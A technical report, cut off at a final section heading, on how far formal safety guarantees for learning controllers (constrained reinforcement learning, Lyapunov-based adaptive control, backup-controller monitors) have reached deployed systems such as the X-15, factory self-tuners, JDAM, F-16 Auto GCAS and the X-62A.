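# Formal Safety Guarantees for Learning Systems: Have They Shaped Deployed Control Systems?

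## What a safe-learning guarantee promises, and what counts as adoption

A formal guarantee for a learning system is a theorem that a stated safety property holds, always or with a stated probability, if certain assumptions are true. Researchers in control engineering and machine learning have proved such theorems since the 1960s, for aircraft controllers that adjust themselves in flight, robots that learn to walk, and software that tunes a machine by experiment. Engineers have adopted the ideas around the theorems (explicit limits, a check on each action, a trusted backup controller) much more readily than the theorems. Where a proof does hold on a working machine, it usually covers a simple component that supervises the learner, not the learner's own behaviour.

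### Learning by trial and error

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves a policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This involves exploration, which means trying actions whose results the system cannot yet predict. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone as an example. The drone earns reward for reaching its target, but wind and other aircraft can endanger it on the way. Designers can subtract reward for every crash, but the drone has to crash before this has any effect, and even a trained policy may choose an unsafe action.

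Crashes that do no harm in a simulator break hardware and can injure people on a physical machine, and there may be many of them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary learner typically explores at random and repeats bad actions several times before reaching a good policy.

The harm can also come well after the mistake. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no limit now can put the system where no later action will save it. The drone article gives an example on a grid where some cells contain buildings. From one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, and on either course a gust can carry it into the wall. The drone should never enter that cell, even though it has not yet hit anything there. A useful safety check therefore has to look several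 steps ahead.

Safe exploration is learning by trial while keeping every trial, not only the final policy, within safety limits. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) treats safety during learning and safety of the finished policy as separate needs. Certifying a robot to work near people depends on the finished policy, but the robot can wreck itself long before training ends.

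The standard way to write a safety limit into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A CMDP adds rewards and also a cost, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy that earns the most reward on average while its average cost stays at or below a limit d. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the problem in essentially this form:

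maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ βᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, and E is the average over many episodes, each a single run from start to finish. R and C are the reward and the cost of taking action a in state s at step t. The discount factors γ and β are between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later steps count for less. Constrained reinforcement learning is the family of methods for finding a good policy for a CMDP. Constrained policy optimisation is a well-known example.

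### Four strengths of promise

Two theorems can both be about "safety" and rule out very different things. It helps to keep four strengths apart:

- An absolute promise is that the system never violates the limit, in any episode or at any step.
- A probabilistic promise is that the system never violates the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.01.
- An average promise, the kind that a CMDP expresses, is that the cost stays within d on average over many episodes.
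- An eventual promise is that the limit holds once learning has converged. It leaves the trials before that point uncovered.

Brunke and colleagues use a similar ranking, with hard constraints at the top, probabilistic ones below, and average cost limits at the lowest level, where a design only encourages safety. Many algorithms for CMDPs guarantee safety only eventually. One popular type adds the cost to the objective as a penalty, raising the penalty weight when the average cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost falls below d. The weight may eventually settle, but Goodall and colleagues warn that the policy often swings back and forth across the limit during training.

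Suppose a designer sets d at 0.01 expected collisions per episode. A policy that averages one collision every 100 episodes meets that limit, even though it will collide about 100 times over 10,000 episodes. So does a policy that has no collisions in 999 episodes and ten in the thousandth. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, concludes that a system under an average limit needs further protection at each step while it runs.

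One stricter form of the CMDP, described in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires each episode's total cost to stay within its budget with probability 1, not just on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two requirements on a toy problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If damage only has to average 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. One episode in six then ends with no damage, and about 13 in 100 end with more than twice the limit.

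Discounting can weaken an average limit further. Goodall and colleagues observe that a policy can reduce its discounted cost by pushing violations far into the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at step 500 of every episode would still meet a limit of 0.01.

The strength of a probabilistic promise depends on the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues define theirs for each time step. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second makes 500 in ten seconds. If each step were safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of ten safe seconds would be about 0.0066.

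Whether an average promise is weaker than a probabilistic one depends on how the designer sets the cost and its limit. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the average limit as more lenient, and it is when the limit is loose. But Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a suitable average limit can imply a probabilistic one. If the cost is the undiscounted number of unsafe steps in an episode, and its expected value is at most δ, then the probability of any violation is also at most δ, because the expected number of unsafe steps cannot be smaller than the probability of at least one. In the collision example, an undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore means that at least 99 per cent of episodes are free of collisions. The reverse does not hold, because a policy that has collisions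 in only one episode in 100 may have several in that episode, which would raise the average above 0.01.

An absolute guarantee is the natural choice when a single violation would be catastrophic, but it is also the most demanding kind. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that hard limits need accurate models and make a system cautious. It suggests using soft penalties during training and a hard check on actions once the machine is running.

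### The assumptions behind the theorem

Every promise of this kind has the form "if these assumptions hold, then the system respects the limit". The proof covers only the step from the "if" to the "then"; somebody still has to establish the "if" for a particular machine. The usual assumptions are these:

- The designer knows the dynamics, meaning how the machine responds to commands. In a weaker version the designer knows the form of the equations and lacks only some numbers in them, such as the mass of a payload.
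- The system has a safe starting point, either a state or an initial policy that someone has already shown to be safe.
- The relevant functions are smooth, so that a small change in a setting produces a small change in the result. SafeOpt, a method for tuning machines by experiment, relies on this to judge untried settings from tried ones nearby.
- Noise has a known bound. Gusts, sensor errors and effects missing from the model stay within a stated size.
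- The specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, is correct.

The last assumption is the hardest to test, because no further document exists to test it against. A filter can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* remarks, but it cannot ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle. Engineers also narrow specifications on purpose. Krasowski and colleagues report that practical work on cars and robots often requires only "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation.

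A safety guarantee can be stronger when more is known about the system. According to Goodall and colleagues' account of safety filters, an exact model of the safety-relevant dynamics can support an absolute guarantee, known transition probabilities support a definite risk figure, and a model learned from data supports only a statement at some level of confidence. Krasowski and colleagues add that the model may be crude, provided it covers everything the real system might do. Without such a model, provably safe methods do not apply. Soft methods can still be used, and they usually become safer after enough training, but without a proof.

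The humanoid and drone experiments of Mestres and colleagues show how wide the gap between a theorem and a machine can be. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm keeps the policy within a small margin of the safety limit through a given number of updates. The proof requires a safe initial policy, a smooth constraint and enough trial episodes for each update, a number that grows with the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. With illustrative values of 100,000 parameters, gradient samples no larger than 1, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a failure chance of 1 in 100,000 per update, the formula gives about 490 million episodes per update.

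Nobody trains a robot that way, including this team. They trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then transferred them to the real machines, where the drone avoided approaching obstacles. They acknowledge that the training met neither the required number of episodes nor the theorem's condition on step size, and that they had no tight bounds for the errors in their estimates. They also trained with an average cost because the directly probabilistic version tended to stall learning. In simulation, the resulting policies broke their limits far less often than policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, which is good evidence for the algorithm but very little for the theorem.

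Because it is hard to prove anything about a learned policy, many designers prove properties of a separate component instead. A safety filter checks each proposed action and blocks or alters those it classes as unsafe; shields and control barrier functions are two common ways to build one. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), any algorithm may propose a command, and the filter applies or modifies it in real time. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one leaves its permitted range; for a drone, it may only brake or land. Krasowski and colleagues set out the proof as an induction. The system starts in a state that has at least one verified action. The filter passes an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and has a verified action of its own, so a safe action is always available. The filter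 may reject harmless actions, but it must never pass a dangerous one. The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so engineers can retrain or replace the learner without redoing it.

### Grading adoption

A research team can prove a theorem and demonstrate its method on a robot without changing any product, so the number of papers or demonstrations is a poor measure of influence. This report therefore distinguishes four levels of adoption.

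| Adoption level | What runs on the system | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee in force | The component that the theorem covers, with the theorem's assumptions true | Can an outsider name the theorem and find evidence for each assumption on this system? |
| Method used without its guarantee | The algorithm from the theorem, with some assumption false or unchecked | Does the algorithm run although at least one assumption fails or lacks evidence? |
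| Idea borrowed | A different algorithm, built around a concept from the research, such as a cost limit | Do the designers' own documents use the concept but not the method that carries the proof? |
| No visible influence | A system with no known link to the research | Do public documents lack any trace of the theorem, the method or the concept? |

The robots of Mestres and colleagues belong at the second level. When the public record does not settle whether an assumption holds, the lower grade applies. "Idea borrowed" requires a documented connection, not just a resemblance, because engineers built limits and backup systems long before anyone studied safe learning. "No visible influence" means only that the available documents show none. Companies publish little about their controllers, and an engineer may have drawn on a theorem without writing it down.

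A system's adoption level is separate from where it runs. In routine use, the system does its ordinary job with no planned end. A field trial is a time-limited test on a real system, and a laboratory demonstration runs on the researchers' own equipment under conditions they arrange. For example, a guarantee can be in force in a laboratory demonstration, while a product with millions of users can use only an idea from the research.

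*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives examples from outside the laboratory. The Chinese retailer Alibaba routinely uses a learned policy to restock all products on its Tmall site. BCOOLER, a learned controller for building cooling systems, had field trials of about three months at each of two sites. A study of stock-order execution counts as neither routine use nor a field trial, because it used a year and a half of detailed NASDAQ data but involved no live trading.

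Rawat finds that many papers with "real-world" in their description report only simulations or tests on historical data. To count a case as production use, Rawat looks for documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how its effect was measured. Few cases meet this standard, and in those that do, the learner typically controls one narrow part of an older system, such as a single setting in a video encoder or the parameters of an existing bidding rule. A theorem about the learned policy would cover only that part, and the safety of the whole depends heavily on the older system around it.

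## Adaptive control: the first learning controllers with stability proofs

Adaptive control is the oldest field in which theorems apply to the learner itself rather than to a component that supervises it. An adaptive controller changes its own gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to measurements or commands, while the machine runs. Aircraft designers wanted such controllers in the 1950s because no single gain suits both dense air, where a tail surface turns an aircraft sharply, and the edge of the atmosphere, where the same surface has almost no effect.

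An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each gain in the direction that reduced the current error. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that the rule could make an aircraft unstable if the adjustment lagged behind the error. In the mid-1960s, researchers instead started with the stability proof they wanted and chose an adjustment rule that made the proof work.

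### The proof in the simplest case

The standard design is model-reference adaptive control. Take a machine with one measured quantity x, such as roll rate, and one control input u, such as the angle of a control surface:

ẋ = a x + b u

The dot means "rate of change of". The designer knows the sign of b, which gives the direction the machine moves when pushed, but not the values of the constants a and b. The design has five steps.

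1. Choose a reference model, which describes how the machine ought to respond to a command r: ẋₘ = −aₘ xₘ + bₘ r, with aₘ > 0.
2. Use a controller with two adjustable gains, θ and k: u = θ x + k r. If the designer knew a and b, the ideal gains θ\* and k\* would follow from a + bθ\* = −aₘ and bk\* = bₘ, and the machine would behave exactly like the model.
3. Measure the tracking error e = x − xₘ. Substituting the controller into the machine's equation gives ė = −aₘ e + b(θ − θ\*)x + b(k − k\*)r.
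4. Update the gains continuously by θ̇ = −γ sign(b) e x and k̇ = −γ sign(b) e r, where γ > 0 sets the speed of adaptation.
5. Define a Lyapunov function, a single number V that measures how far the whole system is from perfect behaviour:

V = ½e² + (|b|/2γ) [(θ − θ\*)² + (k − k\*)²]

Nobody can compute V, because it contains the unknown ideal gains. The proof needs only its rate of change:

V̇ = −aₘe² + be[(θ − θ\*)x + (k − k\*)r] − |b| sign(b) e[(θ − θ\*)x + (k − k\*)r] = −aₘe²

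The two bracketed terms cancel because |b| sign(b) = b, and the update rule in step 4 was chosen to make them cancel. V therefore decreases at the rate aₘe² and never rises, so the error and both gains stay bounded. Since V cannot fall below zero, the squared error integrated over time is at most V(0)/aₘ. For any bounded command, the error must then shrink to zero.

For example, let a = −1, b = 2 and aₘ = bₘ = 3. The ideal gains are θ\* = −1 and k\* = 1.5. If the controller starts with no error, θ = −0.65 and k = 1.14, and γ = 1, then V(0) is about 0.25, so the error can never exceed 0.71.

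The theorem guarantees that the error eventually vanishes, but not within any given time. The bound on the error holds at all times, but its size depends on θ\* and k\*, so a designer can calculate it only with some prior range for a and b. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the gains reach their ideal values. V̇ contains only e, so the gains can settle at any values that give zero error. Annaswamy and Fradkov count this as a strength, because the machine behaves acceptably before learning is complete. To find the true values, the controller needs persistent excitation, meaning signals varied enough to keep revealing how the machine responds.

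Proofs for harder cases took longer. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), full stability proofs for discrete-time controllers came at the end of the 1970s and held only under some ideal conditions. When the controller measures only the machine's output and not its whole state, the designer must also know the relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of delay between the input and its effect on the output.

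### The X-15

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before these proofs existed. In lecture slides, Bernhardsson and Åström call the years from 1950 to 1970 "the brave period", when teams built a system around an idea and flight-tested it without analysis.

The best-known example is the MH-96, which Honeywell built and NASA flew on the third X-15 rocket plane. The MH-96 had a reference model, but its gain rule was not based on a Lyapunov function. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised its gain until it began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. High gain made the aircraft follow the model closely but kept the system permanently near its stability limit.

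The system first flew on the X-15 in December 1961 and made 65 flights. NASA found that the aircraft responded almost identically across nearly all aerodynamic flight conditions, and that designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data beforehand. But pilot commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at the wrong time. The gain also sometimes rose past the stable limit, and mechanical nonlinearities and saturated electronics then made the aircraft's motions diverge.

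On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the flight largely from radio transcripts. An electrical disturbance degraded control at 85,000 feet, a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre went too far, and the nose began to drift off heading. At the aircraft's peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the nose was 15 degrees to the right of its heading. The aircraft turned further as it descended and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then in an inverted dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate and prevented further recovery.

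On this account, the adaptive controller removed the last chance of recovery but did not start the chain of events. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss to combined failures in electrical power, instrumentation and flight control, which affected the pilot's decisions, and to oversights in the cockpit interface design. The original investigators also blamed vertigo, as Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts, and recommended a heading display in the ground control room.

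Dydek and colleagues then simulated a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof. It recovered from the simulated failure, and they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation is too limited to support that conclusion, because it represents the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface and does not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the pilot's disorientation. It is decent evidence that a better gain rule would have tolerated one damaged surface.

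The MH-96 counts as "no visible influence" for the stability theorems because the Air Force ordered it in 1959, several years before anyone derived an adaptive controller from a Lyapunov function.

### A proved controller that goes unstable

The proofs of the late 1970s did not settle the matter either. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that controllers with valid stability proofs could go unstable under conditions that every physical machine meets. They used the example above (a = −1, b = 2) and added some fast dynamics that the controller's designer had ignored:

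y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

Here y is the output and s means "take the rate of change". The second factor settles about 15 times faster than the first, so it is natural to leave it out.

With fixed gains, the omission does little harm. Every negative θ gives a stable system in the designer's first-order model, while the fuller model becomes unstable only when θ drops below about −17. Since the ideal value is −1, the feedback could be about 17 times too strong before causing instability. Engineers call this factor the gain margin and routinely check it in conventional design.

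Adaptation can use up the margin. Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant command of 2 and added a small sine wave, 0.5 sin 8t, to the measured output. The output appeared to settle, but θ kept drifting, and the system became unstable within ten minutes of simulated time.

The gains drift because the update rule multiplies the error by the measurement. Both now contain the same sine wave, and a sine wave multiplied by itself averages above zero, so the rule shifts θ a little further in the same direction on every cycle. A constant command does not correct this drift, because many pairs of gains give the same steady output. In this example, any pair with k = 0.5 − θ holds the output at the command, including θ = −1 with k = 1.5 and θ = −17 with k = 17.5. The gains move along this line until the real system becomes unstable, at values where the designer's model is still stable.

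A wave at 16.1 radians per second made the system unstable much sooner. At that frequency, the neglected dynamics delay the correction so much that it reinforces the wave. Making the disturbance smaller only delays the failure, which takes about four times as long if the disturbance remaining at the output is halved.

The theorem remains true, but it assumes no disturbance and a known relative degree, and the designer had taken the relative degree to be one when it was three. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other kinds of control. By 1985 they were willing to accept these algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a known stable backup controller.

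Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, replied in the same journal issue that the trouble came from poor excitation. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. Both gains settle if the command is a slow and sufficiently large sine wave. Åström added that several practical systems already monitored excitation and, when it was poor, either injected extra signals or switched adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues had already cautioned that even a well-excited system may tolerate only an extremely small disturbance. Åström was probably right about practice. But the stability proof did not cover a monitor that switches off adaptation, so he was conceding that the original theorem was not enough.

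### Repairs and their costs

In the scalar proof, adding a disturbance v, never larger than v̄, to the machine's equation changes the derivative of V to V̇ = −aₘe² + ev. V still falls whenever the error exceeds v̄/aₘ, but below that level V can rise, and nothing stops the gains from drifting. Researchers responded by changing the update rule, though each change has a drawback.

- A dead zone stops the update while the error is smaller than a threshold such as v̄/aₘ, so noise alone cannot move the gains. The designer needs a bound on the disturbance, and the controller never corrects errors below the threshold.
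- Leakage adds a term −σθ to the update for θ, and a similar term for k, which constantly pulls the gains towards zero. It needs no bound on the disturbance. But the pull continues even when the gains are ideal and the error is zero, so the controller gives up perfect tracking on an undisturbed machine as well.
- Projection confines each gain to a preset range. In the example above, a range from −5 to 0 for θ contains the ideal value and stays well away from −17. The designer has to know such a range in advance, which is some of the knowledge that adaptation was meant to replace.

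Projection alone does not guarantee stability, because the gains still move within their range and interact with the neglected dynamics. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) gives a stability proof for linear machines whose whole state the controller can measure, and describes robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem. Another approach is to adapt slowly, and *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a stability criterion for this case. However, slow adaptation is less useful after a sudden failure, when a pilot would most want the controller to adapt.

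The repaired theorems are also weaker. They guarantee only that the error stays within a bound that grows with the disturbance, not that it vanishes. The bound can be loose enough to allow what Annaswamy and Fradkov call bursting, in which the gains of a poorly excited system drift while the error stays small, until the error briefly becomes large and the gains readjust.

### Factories and guided bombs

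Industry adopted a related design, the self-tuning regulator. At each time step it estimates the coefficients of a simple model of the process from recent data, then computes the controller that would be best if those estimates were exact. Åström, in *Travels in Process Reality*, describes a self-tuning regulator that ran on a paper machine and appeared in a 1974 conference paper, about five years before the stability proofs. The 1975 workshop paper *Self tuning regulators* describes the construction of such algorithms as partly heuristic and calls it "an empirical fact" that in several cases they converge to the right controller.

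The Swedish company ASEA turned the idea into a commercial product, Novatune, in 1981. By 1984 the business had 30 people and sales of 50 million kronor at internal prices. Åström says it worked very well "because of good people". In *Practical Experiences with the ASEA Novatune*, one user reports better control of a yarn tunnel.

As Annaswamy and Fradkov state it, the basic theorem for these regulators covers a noise-free process whose delay and order the designer knows exactly, and it excludes processes that first respond in the wrong direction. Every paper mill process has noise. Extensions to noisy processes exist, but they require further assumptions, and the public accounts of these products do not show that anyone checked those assumptions at each plant. Self-tuning regulators therefore belong in the category "method used without its guarantee".

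Many factories adopted a more modest form of adaptive control. *Industrial Adaptive Controllers Based on Frequency Response Techniques* (Hägglund and Åström, 1991) describes products that measure how a process responds and then automatically set the gains of an ordinary industrial controller. These products count as "idea borrowed" because they find their own gains but use a different algorithm from the one in the stability proofs.

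The strongest candidate for a deployed learning controller with a formal guarantee is military. Kevin Wise and Eugene Lavretsky of Boeing developed adaptive autopilots that add a learned correction to a conventional controller. Annaswamy and Fradkov, citing Wise, report that the technology has been used on systems including the X-36, a tailless research aircraft, and the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The JDAM is in routine use, so a learning controller backed by a stability theorem has gone well beyond the laboratory.

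The public record does not show whether approval rested on the proof, the flight tests or conventional stability margins. Annaswamy and Fradkov name the platforms but do not describe how they were cleared for use. In *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)*, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports that the weapon lands within 5 metres of the target with satellite navigation and within 30 metres without it, and describes planning for operational tests of a version for moving targets. This evidence concerns the whole weapon and would look the same whether or not the autopilot had a proof.

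Conventional margins may have mattered too. The X-15 redesign by Dydek, Lavretsky and colleagues starts with a baseline controller built by standard methods and uses adaptation only to restore the baseline's performance after damage. Engineers can check the gain margin of such a baseline in the usual way with adaptation switched off. Adaptation is also less risky on a bomb, which carries no crew and flies once, briefly, so slow drift has little time to build up.

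There is no public evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold on the weapon, so the JDAM autopilot also gets the lower grade, "method used without its guarantee". Boeing may have internal analyses that would justify a higher grade.

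## Aircraft: backup controllers and verified collision avoidance

By 1985, Rohrs and colleagues were willing to accept an adaptive controller if engineers could switch to a known stable one when the adaptive one misbehaved. Aerospace engineers have since built a design method around that idea, called run-time assurance or, in its switching form, the Simplex architecture. An unproved controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether a trusted controller could still recover the aircraft, and control switches to the trusted controller before recovery becomes impossible.

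The method appeals to aerospace engineers because testing alone cannot establish the safety levels that aviation requires. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one expected about once in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Conventional verification of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). A monitor and a simple recovery manoeuvre are much easier to verify.

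### The switching condition

Let x be the present state of the machine, u_des the command that the learned controller wants, and u_b the backup controller's command. F(x, u) is a prediction of the state one time step later if the machine carries out command u. The switching rule is:

u = u_des if F(x, u_des) is in S; otherwise u = u_b

S is the safe set. It contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits forever.

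Suppose a car's brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, so S contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller commands a constant speed. If the wall is 43 metres away, the car would be 41 metres from it at the next check, so the monitor allows the command. If the wall is 41 metres away, the car would be 39 metres from it at the next check, which is too close to stop. The backup controller therefore brakes immediately, and the car stops 1 metre from the wall.

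For most machines, nobody can write S down as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state. It accepts the learned command if the simulated recovery stays within every limit and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. A car might end at a standstill, and a fixed-wing aircraft might end in a circular holding pattern. The backup controller can even be unverified, because if it fails to find a new recovery, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

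A machine that starts in S never leaves it. The proof is the induction that Krasowski and colleagues use for safety filters, which requires that a safe action always be available. Here the backup controller supplies that action.

This guarantee is absolute, but it covers only the limits, not how well the learned controller does its task. A very poor controller could trigger the backup at every step and never finish a mission. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, and they still want some confidence in the primary controller itself.

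The guarantee also depends on F being correct. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second every second, the car in the example needs 50 metres to stop. It still starts braking 41 metres from the wall, so it hits the wall at about 8.5 metres per second. Simulated recoveries also become more sensitive to noise as they get longer, and they check only a finite number of points, so the machine could break a limit between two of them. Engineers can allow for such errors by shrinking S or by simulating a range of possible outcomes, but both make the backup take over more often.

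### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-established backup controller of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out. The US Air Force began retrofitting its F-16s with it in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

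Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5g. The system compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the two intersect, it flies the recovery, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues classify this as a Simplex design that simulates its recovery. Using a single fixed manoeuvre keeps the computation small and lets engineers verify the manoeuvre in advance. The manoeuvre also resembles what pilots learn to do.

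In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the F-16 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's product page, *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli business gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older.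 The F-35 has had the technology since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install it too.

Unwanted activations worried the designers as much as missed ones. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study to define an unwanted activation, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers judged an activation acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. *Keeping the warfighter safe*, from Edwards Air Force Base, describes how engineers later adjusted the path predictions, recoveries and buffers, partly to reduce nuisance activations. Ho,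 Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about their trust in the system for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. There appears to be no public figure for how often the system activates unnecessarily in service.

The designers' requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Auto GCAS therefore does not act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Auto GCAS routinely uses the switching method, but some of the theorem's assumptions do not hold, so it belongs at the level "method used without its guarantee".

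Auto GCAS has no learned components. Its record shows that a monitor can override a highly trained pilot at the last moment, save lives, and be acceptable to the pilots it overrides. That record is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a conscious pilot tries to avoid the ground and rarely needs the backup, while a learned controller might approach the limit on every flight. If a monitor caught 98 per cent of dangerous situations, a controller that needed rescuing once per flight would crash about once every 50 flights.

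### Learned agents on the X-62A

The US military has flown learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator (DARPA, 2023). AI agents then flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In September 2023, they took part in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

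Most of the protection came from equipment older than the AI agents. The X-62A's "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The limits confine experiments to part of what the F-16 can do, which leaves room to recover. The Test Pilot School left the trips unchanged for the AI flights. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called all these tests "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

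The team also had to add structural limits to the agents before the live flights, because the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with two pilots in the cockpit who never had to take over. Edwards Air Force Base also states that nobody had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but 21 flights are very few compared with a standard of one failure in a billion hours. The fact that the pilots never took over also doesn't show how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent.

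The trips are a switching form of run-time assurance, as Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues point out. In a 2022 analysis, they proposed adding a more formal layer inside the trips for a hypothetical test called "Have Leash". A learned controller would fly the aircraft into formation with another jet, and a filter built from control barrier functions would make small corrections to its commands to keep the aircraft from colliding or leaving the test area. The trips would back up the filter, and the safety pilot would back up both. The analysis covers hazards and requirements but reports no flight. On a much smaller scale, in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones as stand-ins for spacecraft and enforced position and velocity limits on controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

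The X-62A flights have since become more demanding. In tests that ended in April 2026, AI agents used live infrared sensor data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The AI also locked onto the targets, which humans had done in the earlier dogfights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user.

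Another project trained agents to evade missiles near the edge of the X-62A's permitted range. It included software to measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). This comparison is valuable because it helps show whether evidence from simulation applies to the real aircraft.

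All of these are field trials. There is no public proof that the X-62A can recover from every state inside its 200-odd limits, so its safety trips also count as "method used without its guarantee". Confidence in the trips comes from more than two decades of flight testing.

### A standard for run-time assurance

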